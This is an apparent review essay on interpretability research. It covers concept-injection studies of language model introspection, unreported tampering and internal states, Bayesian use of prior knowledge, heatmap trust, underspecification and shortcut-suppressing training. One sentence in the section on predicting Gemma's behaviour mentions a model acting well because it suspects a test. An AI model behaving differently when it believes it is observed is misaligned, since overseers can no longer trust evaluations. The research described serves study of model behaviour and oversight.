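Lindsey proposes that a model's description of its internal state shows introspective awareness if it meets four criteria. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different description. The state must influence the description internally, so that the model doesn't just infer the state from its own earlier output. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state before or while describing it, which Lindsey calls a metacognitive representation.

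The last criterion excludes cases where a vector only makes the model more likely to say a particular word. If that word is "love", the model may complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered anything about its own state. The same effect would explain why a model with an injected bread vector says "bread". The model's report that there was an injection at all is more surprising, because the bread vector has no obvious connection with the idea of being injected. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence for a metacognitive representation but acknowledges that the experiments don't demonstrate one. In the 2026 version of the paper, Lindsey also stresses that "failures of introspection remain the norm".

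### A push towards "yes"

Adding a vector might simply make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. Lindsey tested this with 20 questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injection did not increase the number of "yes" answers. However, counting answers can miss a large shift toward "yes". If the log odds of "yes" rise from −12 to −6, the probability of "yes" is still only 0.25%.

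Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, therefore measured the log odds themselves in Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a concept into a sentence and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. Without an injection, the log odds of "yes" were −3.96. Injecting at the first layer with a strength of 5 raised them by 3.19, increasing the probability of "yes" from about 2% to 32%. But the same injection raised the log odds of "yes" to factual questions like the one about breathing underwater by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. So the yes-or-no question provides no evidence of introspection in this model. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about small models but warns that it may not apply to one as large as Claude Opus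 4.

A general push towards "yes" can't help a model choose between sentences, so Hahami and colleagues also showed it ten sentences and asked which one contained the injected thought. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time (chance is 10%), and could tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection up to 83% of the time (chance is 50%). Both results come from injections in the first few layers, and accuracy fell to chance for injections in later ones. An injection that early is almost like changing the words, so the model may only have noticed which sentence was unusual. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) provides some evidence against this. Three models could locate an injection among ten positions better than chance, but did poorly when the researchers wrote the concept word at one of those positions instead of injecting it.

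Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. On simple factual questions, injection tended to lower the odds of "yes" in both models. To test whether the experiment's wording encouraged "yes", they kept the wording but changed the claim. With injections at layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen agreed in 29% of trials that it could feel hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. At the same layer, averaged over all strengths, it reported an injected thought in 54% of trials. So this kind of prompt does create some bias towards "yes", but apparently not enough to explain the whole effect at that layer.

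When Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into Qwen at many layers, it said "yes" as often when asked whether a different model had received a thought as when asked about itself. At the remaining layers, Qwen said "yes" more often about itself, which they once took as evidence that the model has direct access to its own state. They gave up this interpretation after finding that a longer prompt about Qwen itself also reduced detection, so the gap may have come from prompt length.

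Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, gave a different argument against a simple bias towards "yes". If a vector works by pushing the model along a single direction towards "yes", the opposite vector should push it towards "no". They took pairs of concepts that Google's Gemma 3 27B detected fairly often, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference and its opposite separately. In 23% of 1,000 pairs, both led the model to report an injection, compared with only 3% of pairs of concepts that the model rarely detected. A push along one direction can't explain why opposite vectors both work, although a single direction did explain part of the variation between concepts.

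### Detecting an injection without naming it

Lindsey's 20% counts only answers that both detect the injection and name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald studied the two abilities separately, using 821 concepts. At the best layer for each, Qwen detected 54% of injections and named 14% correctly, and Llama detected 32% and named 13%. These rates exclude incoherent answers, and the grading was lenient enough to accept "weather" for lightning. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

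Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The other wrong guesses tended to be concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partly recognised the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Qwen's tendency to guess "apple" may explain why, under injection, it claimed a special interest in fruit in 23% of trials, an exception among the control questions.

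Three further experiments suggest that naming the injected concept depends on something other than detecting the injection. Replacing "Ok" with the concept word in the model's earlier reply increased correct naming more than detection. When the injection stopped before Qwen began to answer, detection stayed about the same, but Qwen mentioned the concept less often for injections at later layers. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words on average, while correct ones took 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, and that the continuing injection gradually pushes the guess towards the right concept.

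This explanation may not cover every case. For injections at layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection made no clear difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Some information about the concept evidently remained in the activations Qwen had stored while reading the prompt. That information could make Qwen more likely to say the word without recognising the concept as an injected thought.

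### A failed replication on Llama 3.1 405B

An independent attempt to repeat Lindsey's result on Llama 3.1 405B found no successful answers in 400 trials, and no false positives in 80 trials without injection. The trials covered just two concepts and injected them at layer 84 of 126, to match the position that worked best in Claude. A few further tests used layers 70 to 100. These tests are too narrow to show that only Claude has this ability.

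Lederman and Mahowald got their best results with the same model at layer 30. At layer 80, it named the concept correctly in only 0.7% of trials. At that rate, 400 independent trials would all fail about 6% of the time. Trials with the same two concepts are not independent, so the chance that all of them fail is higher. The failed replication is therefore evidence that the best layer varies between models, but only weak evidence that Llama can't detect injections.

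### Disturbed activations and strange prompts

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that a model might detect something irregular without monitoring its own activations in particular. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not alter its activations. When the only possible answers were "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B often classified these prompts as injections. Neither answer was correct, so this is not a serious error.

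The more informative test also offered "manipulated prompt" as an answer. Llama performed close to chance and favoured "injected thought", while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Neither could reliably tell an injected thought from a manipulated prompt, even though the strange instruction was in the prompt. A third model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rarely reported any manipulation. The models' answers also changed with the wording of the question, so some of the failures may have occurred because the task was hard to understand.

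This does not mean that the text explains Lindsey's result, because trials with and without an injection used the same words. Only the activations could have caused the difference in the answers. In one experiment, Lederman and Mahowald put the concept word, such as "Bread", in place of "Ok" in the model's own earlier reply. Although the word was visibly out of place, neither model ever reported an injection when there was none. However, an instruction to be obsessed with bread is a much stronger disturbance, and the two studies used different models.

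Singh and colleagues found a clearer problem in biofeedback, another test of self-monitoring. Researchers calculate a number from a model's activations on each sentence and use it to sort the sentences into groups. They then show the model some sentences labelled by group and ask it to label a new one. A simple classifier that saw only the embeddings of the words did about as well as the model, so success need not mean that the model has access to its own activations. In a related test, the task was to tell whether Gemma had relied on its own knowledge or on a false statement in the prompt. The classifier was right 57% of the time and Gemma 48%, while always choosing the most common label would have been right 42% of the time.

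A further control used labels from a classifier trained on shuffled data, so the labels no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The models' accuracy dropped nearly to the level of always choosing the most common label. The original success could therefore have come from understanding the sentences, but the control doesn't prove this, because a direction learned from shuffled data may hardly affect the model's other computations and so be harder to report.

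Singh and colleagues object to injection experiments partly because of how they define introspection. Every answer a language model gives depends on its activations. When a model classifies a film review as positive, it uses its representation of the review, but nobody calls this introspection. Singh and colleagues would reserve the word for a second process that is about the model's own computation and can fail independently of it. By this standard, an experiment that only examines answers cannot show that a model introspects.

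### How post-training affects detection

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism inside Gemma 3 27B, using 500 concepts. They compared the base model, trained only to predict text, with the version Google trained further as an assistant. They also tested the assistant after removing a direction in its activations that controls whether it refuses requests.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Reported an injection when there was one | Reported one when there was none |
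|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The assistant's figures are for a strength of 2. At a strength of 4, it detected about 39% of injections. The base model reported injections about equally often with and without one, so its answers don't indicate whether a concept was injected. The large increase after removing the refusal direction suggests that training the model to refuse requests also makes it less likely to report what it detects.

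The researchers then examined OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. After learning to imitate good answers, the model still couldn't distinguish real injections from false ones. It first did so after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. When Macar and colleagues repeated this stage, the detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above the false-positive rate. The difference was only 0.6 points when they shuffled which answer in each pair was labelled better. Training on the better answers alone gave a false-positive rate 13.5 points above the detection rate.

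The subject of the training pairs hardly mattered, since any one category of data was enough to produce the improvement. This makes it less likely that the models had learned scripted answers about injected thoughts. Much of the improvement came from eliminating false positives, so preference training may mainly give a model a firm default answer of "no", which an injection can disrupt.

### Features that hold back a report

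Macar and colleagues traced this default in Gemma using transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. They selected the 200 features that most strongly favoured "No" over "Yes" and called them gates. When they injected a concept but set these features to the values they take without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the values from trials with an injection into trials without one, Gemma reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

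The researchers chose the gates because they promote "No", so it makes sense that restoring them leads to more "No" answers. How the gates respond to injections is more informative. The most important gate was most active without an injection and became less active as the injected vector got stronger, whether the vector was added or subtracted. This fits the earlier finding that opposite vectors can both trigger a report. Changing the 200 features that most strongly favoured "Yes" had almost no effect, which is further evidence against a simple push towards "yes".

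The gates respond to what Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers, which are features in earlier layers. Some carriers respond to the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to interjections and abrupt changes of tone. Each of the hundreds of thousands of carriers contributes little. Switching off all the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, even for "monuments", a concept that Gemma never reported. The model can therefore process an injection internally and still answer "no".

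The researchers also trained a single vector to bring out such reports, and added it to the model at all times. On 100 concepts not used in training, it raised detection by 75 percentage points without producing false positives. They conclude that the model had an ability it rarely expressed. This is plausible because the vector left the pattern across layers mostly unchanged. But the training rewarded correct reports, so it could also have created part of the ability.

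Singh and colleagues consider this work an important first step but point out that the circuit might be a general anomaly detector. The evidence carriers for interjections and changes of tone fit that description.

### Detection signals behind a denial

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report a similar difference between internal signals and answers in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and stopped injecting it before asking about it, so the model had to rely on what it had stored. The model almost always denied the injection. But the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities as if it were the last layer, showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers.

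Adding accurate information to the prompt about how introspection might work in language models raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so the prompt didn't simply make the model say "yes" more often. It might still have made the model more likely to say "yes" to any unusual claim while its activations were disturbed, as happened with the cow. This could be tested by giving the model the same information and asking equally unusual questions whose correct answer is "no".

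The researchers also measured how much the answers revealed about which of nine concepts they had injected. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The informative prompt raised the measured amount from 0.62 bits to 1.05 bits, about a third of the maximum. A signal with no information about the concept could not produce this result. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the earlier injection may have made the right word more likely, which would produce the same result without any recognition.

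Later studies have found other internal changes that models do not report. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers changed a word in a model's answer while the model was still writing it. All 19 models assigned lower probability to the text after the change, but they almost never reported tampering. When they did mention something odd, they attributed it to an innocent cause, such as a typing error or a joke. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a model with an injected pain state that changed its behaviour and could be decoded from its activations. Researchers could train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, it reported the state no more often than in matched controls, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points.

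### Which claims survive

There is good evidence that some language models can report a disturbance in their activations. Claude, Gemma, Qwen and Llama models have all done so with few or no false positives, and in the larger models a bias towards "yes" explains only part of the result. This contradicts the assumption that such reports are always invented. But the ability depends heavily on the prompt, the layer and the concept, and nobody has shown that it extends to states that arise without an injection.

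The claim that models can name the concept is less well supported. They name it correctly more often than chance, but the injected vector itself makes the right word more likely, and most of Qwen's wrong guesses were the same word. The evidence is insufficient to show introspection in the fuller sense, where a model represents its own state as its own. Lederman and Mahowald's result with questions about another model is consistent with a vague signal that something is wrong, with no information about where.

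Several studies already include parts of the experiment that could settle this. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compares each model with an observer that sees only the text, to measure how much anyone could infer without access to the activations. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses random directions as well as concept vectors, so that detection can't depend on recognising a concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) asks models that process images to report separately what they saw, whether a concept was injected, and which concept it was.

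In a stronger test, researchers would choose injections and strange prompts that disturb the model equally, end each injection before the answer begins, and ask the model which had occurred. If it could tell them apart, researchers could then reset its gates. If the model relies on a general anomaly detector, resetting them should stop it from reporting either. If it stopped reporting injections but still recognised strange prompts, it would have a separate mechanism for monitoring its own activations.

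## How much weight prior knowledge should get

Prior knowledge was right in some of the cases so far and wrong in others. Always trusting the specialists would have meant rejecting the findings about retinas and modular addition, but always trusting the model might have meant sending asthma patients home. With Bayes' rule, researchers can instead use prior knowledge to set the starting probabilities and update them after each test.

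For a reading R and a test result E, the rule is

P(R | E) = P(E | R) P(R) / Σᵢ P(E | Rᵢ) P(Rᵢ)

P(R) is the probability of the reading before the test, and P(E | R) is the chance of the result if the reading is true. The sum covers all the competing readings, so the new probabilities also add up to 1.

In an invented example, a heatmap for a network that detects a disease highlights a part of the body that specialists consider irrelevant. A researcher starts with a probability of 0.02 for a discovery, 0.38 for a shortcut or misread association, and 0.60 for an explanation artefact. The finding then passes three tests.

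| | Discovery | Shortcut or misread association | Explanation artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Chance of vanishing under random weights | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Probability after the first test | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Chance of holding at new hospitals | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Probability after the second test | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Chance of appearing when measured without the model | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
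| Probability after the third test | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

For the first test, the products are 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, 0.38 × 0.9 = 0.342 and 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12. They add up to 0.48, so the probability of a discovery is 0.018/0.48, or about 0.04. A shortcut is 19 times as probable as a discovery both before and after this test, so the test doesn't help tell them apart. The third test helps most because a discovery is 16 times as likely to pass it as either alternative.

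The starting probability still matters after three tests. If the researcher had given a discovery a probability of 0.002 and kept the other two in proportion, the final probability would be 0.24. With a starting probability of 0.2, it would be 0.98. So it matters what a prior belief is based on. The belief that a copyright tag reveals nothing about horses deserves almost complete confidence, but the belief that a retina doesn't reveal a patient's sex rested only on what doctors could see.

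### Tests that overlap

Multiplying these chances assumes that, under each reading, passing one test doesn't make passing the next more likely. This assumption can easily fail for the middle column of the example. Suppose one in ten findings in that group is a misread association that holds at every hospital, and the rest are shortcuts that fail elsewhere. Any finding in the group that passes the second test must then be a misread association. A measurement without the model would probably confirm it too, unless the researcher held the confounder fixed. If the chance of passing the third test is therefore 0.8 instead of 0.05, the final probability of a discovery is only 0.28.

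The asthma finding would pass in this way because the records from 78 hospitals already showed the lower death rate. In the extreme case, the third test can only repeat the result of the second, and the probability stays at 0.17. A researcher can reduce the overlap by measuring new patients and allowing for the confounders that specialists already know about. Using prior knowledge to identify confounders is less risky than using it to decide which findings to believe.

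### How people judge explanations

Most people don't do this arithmetic, but look at an explanation and decide whether it makes sense. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) reports an experiment in which this worked well. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow.

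The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, which alters parts of an input and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The explanations evidently helped, but the students already knew that snow isn't part of a wolf. The experiment didn't include a classifier that relied on a surprising but valid cue, so it can't show whether the students would have rejected a discovery just as readily.

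Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, distinguished whether a heatmap matches what people know from whether it is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes the model, since people may confuse the two. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to judge imaginary models, all supposedly 97% accurate. Each heatmap marked either the right or the wrong part of the picture and came with a very high or very low faithfulness score. Participants rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

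One task was to tell two lung conditions apart on X-rays, which the doctors already knew how to do. Another was to tell male from female butterflies, which the researchers taught only to the students. The table shows how much higher the ratings were when the heatmap marked the right part.

| Participants and task | Faithful heatmap | Unfaithful heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays | 1.81 | 1.11 |
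| Students, X-rays | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Students, butterflies (taught) | 1.50 | 1.05 |
| Doctors, butterflies (not taught) | −0.10 | 0.25 |

Rejecting a model that actually relies on the wrong part of the lung can be sensible. Judging a model by an unfaithful heatmap is harder to defend, because such a heatmap gives no information about the model, whichever part it marks. Doctors still rated models much higher when an unfaithful heatmap matched their knowledge. Students showed nearly the same bias after a short lesson on butterflies, so it seems to come from having any expectation at all rather than from years of training.

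The doctors may not have ignored faithfulness entirely. When the heatmap marked the right part, high faithfulness raised their ratings by 0.82, but the increase was not significant after correcting for 36 tests. Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but only one of the four comparisons supporting this was significant.

### Errors that match expectations

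If people test only the findings that surprise them, most of the remaining errors will be in findings they expected. In another invented example, 60 of 100 surprising findings are wrong, as are 20 of 100 expected ones. Researchers test only the surprising findings and catch 90% of the errors there. This leaves 6 errors among the surprising findings and all 20 among the expected ones. Expected findings were a third as likely to be wrong, but they account for 77% of the remaining errors. These errors also appear to confirm what specialists believed, which makes the next surprising finding look less plausible than it should.

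Researchers who develop explanation methods make this mistake too. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), the researchers admit they had thought highly of a heatmap when it marked the words they would have marked themselves. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) criticises the original paper on integrated gradients for judging its heatmaps this way, and warns that relying on intuition "prohibits us from learning from models".

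The same problem affects more formal evaluations. Researchers often score an explanation method by asking people to use it to predict a model's output. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) points out that this is easier when the model does what people already expect, so the score partly reflects their beliefs. In a field experiment, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, 2022) found that feature-based explanations let decision-makers' existing beliefs influence their confidence in the predictions.

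Researchers should also run the tests they use on surprising findings on at least a random sample of the expected ones. For example, comparing a model's heatmap with heatmaps from randomised copies of the model takes no more work when the heatmap looks right than when it looks wrong.

### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

A finding may also depend on which of many possible models the researcher happened to train. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which the number of infected people I changes at the rate

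dI/dt = β (I/N) S − I/D

N is the size of the population, S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early on, S is almost equal to N, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate this difference from early case numbers, but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.7 with D = 2 days and β = 0.3 with D = 10 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. Yet at the peak, 4.5% of the population is infected in the first case and 30% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the result depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure started, so anyone who reported the fitted D as a finding about the disease would be reporting the effect of an arbitrary starting value.

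They also built 1,000 models that predict the pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants are so closely correlated that one can stand in for another, and each model used a different selection. All 1,000 did about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied much more on people of other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. Accurate explanations of these models would name different variants.

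Retraining a model several times shows how much a finding depends on choices made in training. According to D'Amour and colleagues, even networks that differ only in the random numbers used in training can learn different shortcuts. A finding that appears in only one network out of ten is weak evidence of what a model must learn to fit the data. It could still be true of the world, since some models may happen not to use a genetic variant that really affects eye pressure.

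A finding that recurs in every retrained model is more secure, but only as a claim about the data, the training procedure or the explanation method. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes networks trained to sort tiny pictures into two classes. Either of two rules worked perfectly, one based on whether the four corners had the same colour and the other on whether three pixels in the top row all had different colours. Every network learned the corner rule, however often training was restarted, so retraining alone would never have revealed the other rule. A finding caused by a source tag on horse pictures or an artefact of the heatmap method could recur just as reliably, so ten retrained networks don't count as ten independent tests.

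Sometimes a general pattern recurs while its details change. The networks that learned modular addition used different frequencies but all relied on waves. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result for sparse autoencoders, in which individual features changed from one training run to the next but the set of directions they jointly covered was reproducible. The paper recommends treating the level of description as a hypothesis. An unstable feature may mean the researcher has described the computation in too much detail.

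### Whether a model can teach us about the world

Philosophers disagree about how far interpretability evidence can support claims about the world. Some critics say that explanations calculated after training are too approximate for science. But scientists often learn from simplified models that aren't strictly true, and Oh (2024) argues in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that they can learn from approximate explanations in the same way, as long as they acknowledge the limits and test the resulting ideas.

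Oh and Jin (2026) conclude in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation of it can't together justify a claim about causes or mechanisms. A model is reliable if its outputs match the outcomes, and an explanation is faithful if it describes the model accurately. Neither property requires the model to work in the same way as the thing it predicts.

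Their first case concerns networks for detecting Covid-19 in X-rays, which Alex DeGrave and colleagues audited. The networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of an X-ray. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals, which exposed the problem.

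In the second case, testing at more hospitals doesn't help. Suppose sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones at every hospital researchers can test. A network that detects the position and a network that detects the disease then give identical predictions. Telling them apart would take a sick patient in a healthy patient's position, and the data has none. Researchers have to create or find such a case, for example by altering an image or finding a ward that positions everyone alike. To do so, they must already know something about the disease or the ward.

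The third case is a model that gives the right answer for every possible input. The networks that add modulo 113 come close to this, and researchers have a well-supported explanation of how they do it using cosines. That doesn't mean addition itself consists of cosines, because another network could give the same answers by carrying digits, and a faithful explanation of that network would be just as correct.

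Experiments on models can still provide evidence about the world. By Bayes' rule, a test leaves the odds between two hypotheses unchanged if both predict the same result, as Oh and Jin say, but it can still eliminate other hypotheses. In the first example, the finding held at new hospitals, which made shortcuts less likely and raised the probability of a discovery from 0.04 to 0.17. The larger rise, to 0.77, came from a measurement that didn't involve the model, which is the kind of outside evidence that Oh and Jin require.

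Their argument also applies only to claims about how something works. It affects explanations of why men's and women's retinas differ, but not the finding that photographs of the retina contain information about sex.

Oh's earlier paper also required empirical tests, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Oh and Jin still accept explanations as a source of hypotheses, but they add that even using them this way takes outside knowledge, because an explanation alone can't distinguish a promising feature from an accident of the data. Hu and colleagues reach a similar position from neuroscience. They distinguish discoveries within a model, which experiments on the model can establish, from discoveries beyond it, which need independent evidence. They are more optimistic about detailed mechanisms, because these give precise predictions that an experiment could refute. Taking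 hypotheses from explanations and then measuring new eyes, as was done for retinas, meets the standards in all three papers.

### Predicting how a language model will react

If the claim is about the model itself, researchers can experiment on the model directly. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments in *Would this change your answer?* to test whether interpretability tools improve on what a well-informed reader would guess without them. Their automated procedure, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a language model's responses, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

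Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, although the code gives 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused the mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into 1,294 claims that a particular edit would change Gemma's behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the transcript alone or with one of three tools that read Gemma's activations: an activation oracle, which answers questions about them; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes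 them in words; or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features.

| What the predictor could use | AUC with Claude Opus 4.8 | AUC with GPT-5.5 | AUC with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The predictors did take the tools into account. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards "no effect". Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

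One reason is that the tools' output described what was in the prompt and what the model did, but rarely connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only three of 479 true claims. It contained weaker hints for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Taken alone, such a hint should raise the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 61%. But adding the hints to the prediction from the transcript raised the AUC by only 0.001, because they mostly overlapped with what the transcript already showed.

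Plausible descriptions could also mislead. In one task, Gemma chose the streaming channel "xqc" by copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The tool's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. Claude took this as the reason for the choice and wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

The tools may be more useful for suggesting causes than for choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues tested the first use on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped researchers find the cause of some strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, both models had the right cause among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Four cases are few, but the test compares hypotheses from an explanation with hypotheses from general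 knowledge, which the retina study did not do.

These results support giving prior knowledge considerable weight when the behaviour depends on something visible in the prompt, but they provide less evidence about other uses. The predictors could only read activations, because changing activations would have come close to running the experiment. The study also left out behaviour that no simple edit can explain, such as a model acting well because it suspects a test. In a post about the study, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the researchers still see a role for the tools in such cases, but advise treating causal claims based on them only as "suggestive evidence".

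### Training a model to obey prior knowledge

Once researchers have found that a model relies on something it shouldn't, they can train it to stop. Ross and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

λ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙd × gₙd)²

Here gₙd measures how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in feature d of example n. An expert sets Aₙd to 1 if the feature should be irrelevant and to 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only to responses to features the expert has ruled out. The constant λ controls the size of the penalty.

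One test of this method used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square gave away the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network was right on only 55% of the test pictures, compared with 96% on digits without squares. Penalizing the network for sensitivity to the squares overcame the problem. However, a model trained this way may ignore small changes in a feature and still react to large ones.

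Prior knowledge also helped in a text experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. A classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was right 94.0% of the time on messages from the same source but only 57.3% on a separate set of religious texts. After the researchers removed many words that they expected to be useless elsewhere, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the same source but rose to 69.0% on the separate set. Online workers with no training in machine learning also improved the original classifier by choosing words to delete.

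For medical images, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, describe a longer procedure. A program first looks for unusual pictures or unusual features inside the network, and experts decide which of them are medically valid. Sticking plasters, for example, appear mostly beside harmless skin lesions, so a network may treat a plaster as a sign that a lesion is harmless. From a few pictures with plasters, the researchers find a direction h in the network's activations that represents them. Each new picture x gets the score

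s = h · a(x)

where a(x) is its vector of activations. People check the pictures with the highest scores, the researchers improve h, and then they alter the network so that it no longer relies on the plaster. They report that networks for skin cancer, stomach and bowel abnormalities, enlarged hearts and heart disease became more robust.

This procedure can't always separate faults from valid cues. Pahde and colleagues warn that a network may represent the colours of a lesion together with natural skin tone, so suppressing one could weaken the other. The procedure also relies on experts to judge which cues are valid, and the doctors in the X-ray experiment were strongly influenced by whether a heatmap matched their knowledge.

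Discoveries are at risk for the same reason. Ross and colleagues say that a model is right for the right reasons only if its rules generalise well and "conform to domain experts' knowledge about the problem". A model that had found something new would fail the second condition. If ophthalmologists had marked the blood vessels and the optic disc as irrelevant to a patient's sex, the penalty would have pushed the network away from features that later proved to differ between the sexes.

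How much this matters depends on what the model is for. A hospital can reasonably correct its model early, because keeping a shortcut may harm patients, while removing a valid cue loses some accuracy. In research, the same correction destroys the evidence. In the invented example, deleting the cue would have lost a discovery one time in 50 at the start, but one time in six after the first two tests. Researchers can avoid this loss by continuing to test the uncorrected model while the hospital uses the corrected one.

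Ross and colleagues also propose a method that doesn't require experts to rule anything out beforehand. They train a network, then train another with a penalty for using the features the first relied on most, and repeat until accuracy drops. On the tiny pictures, the first network used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third found no rule that worked. An expert can then compare the accurate models and investigate an unfamiliar rule before rejecting it.
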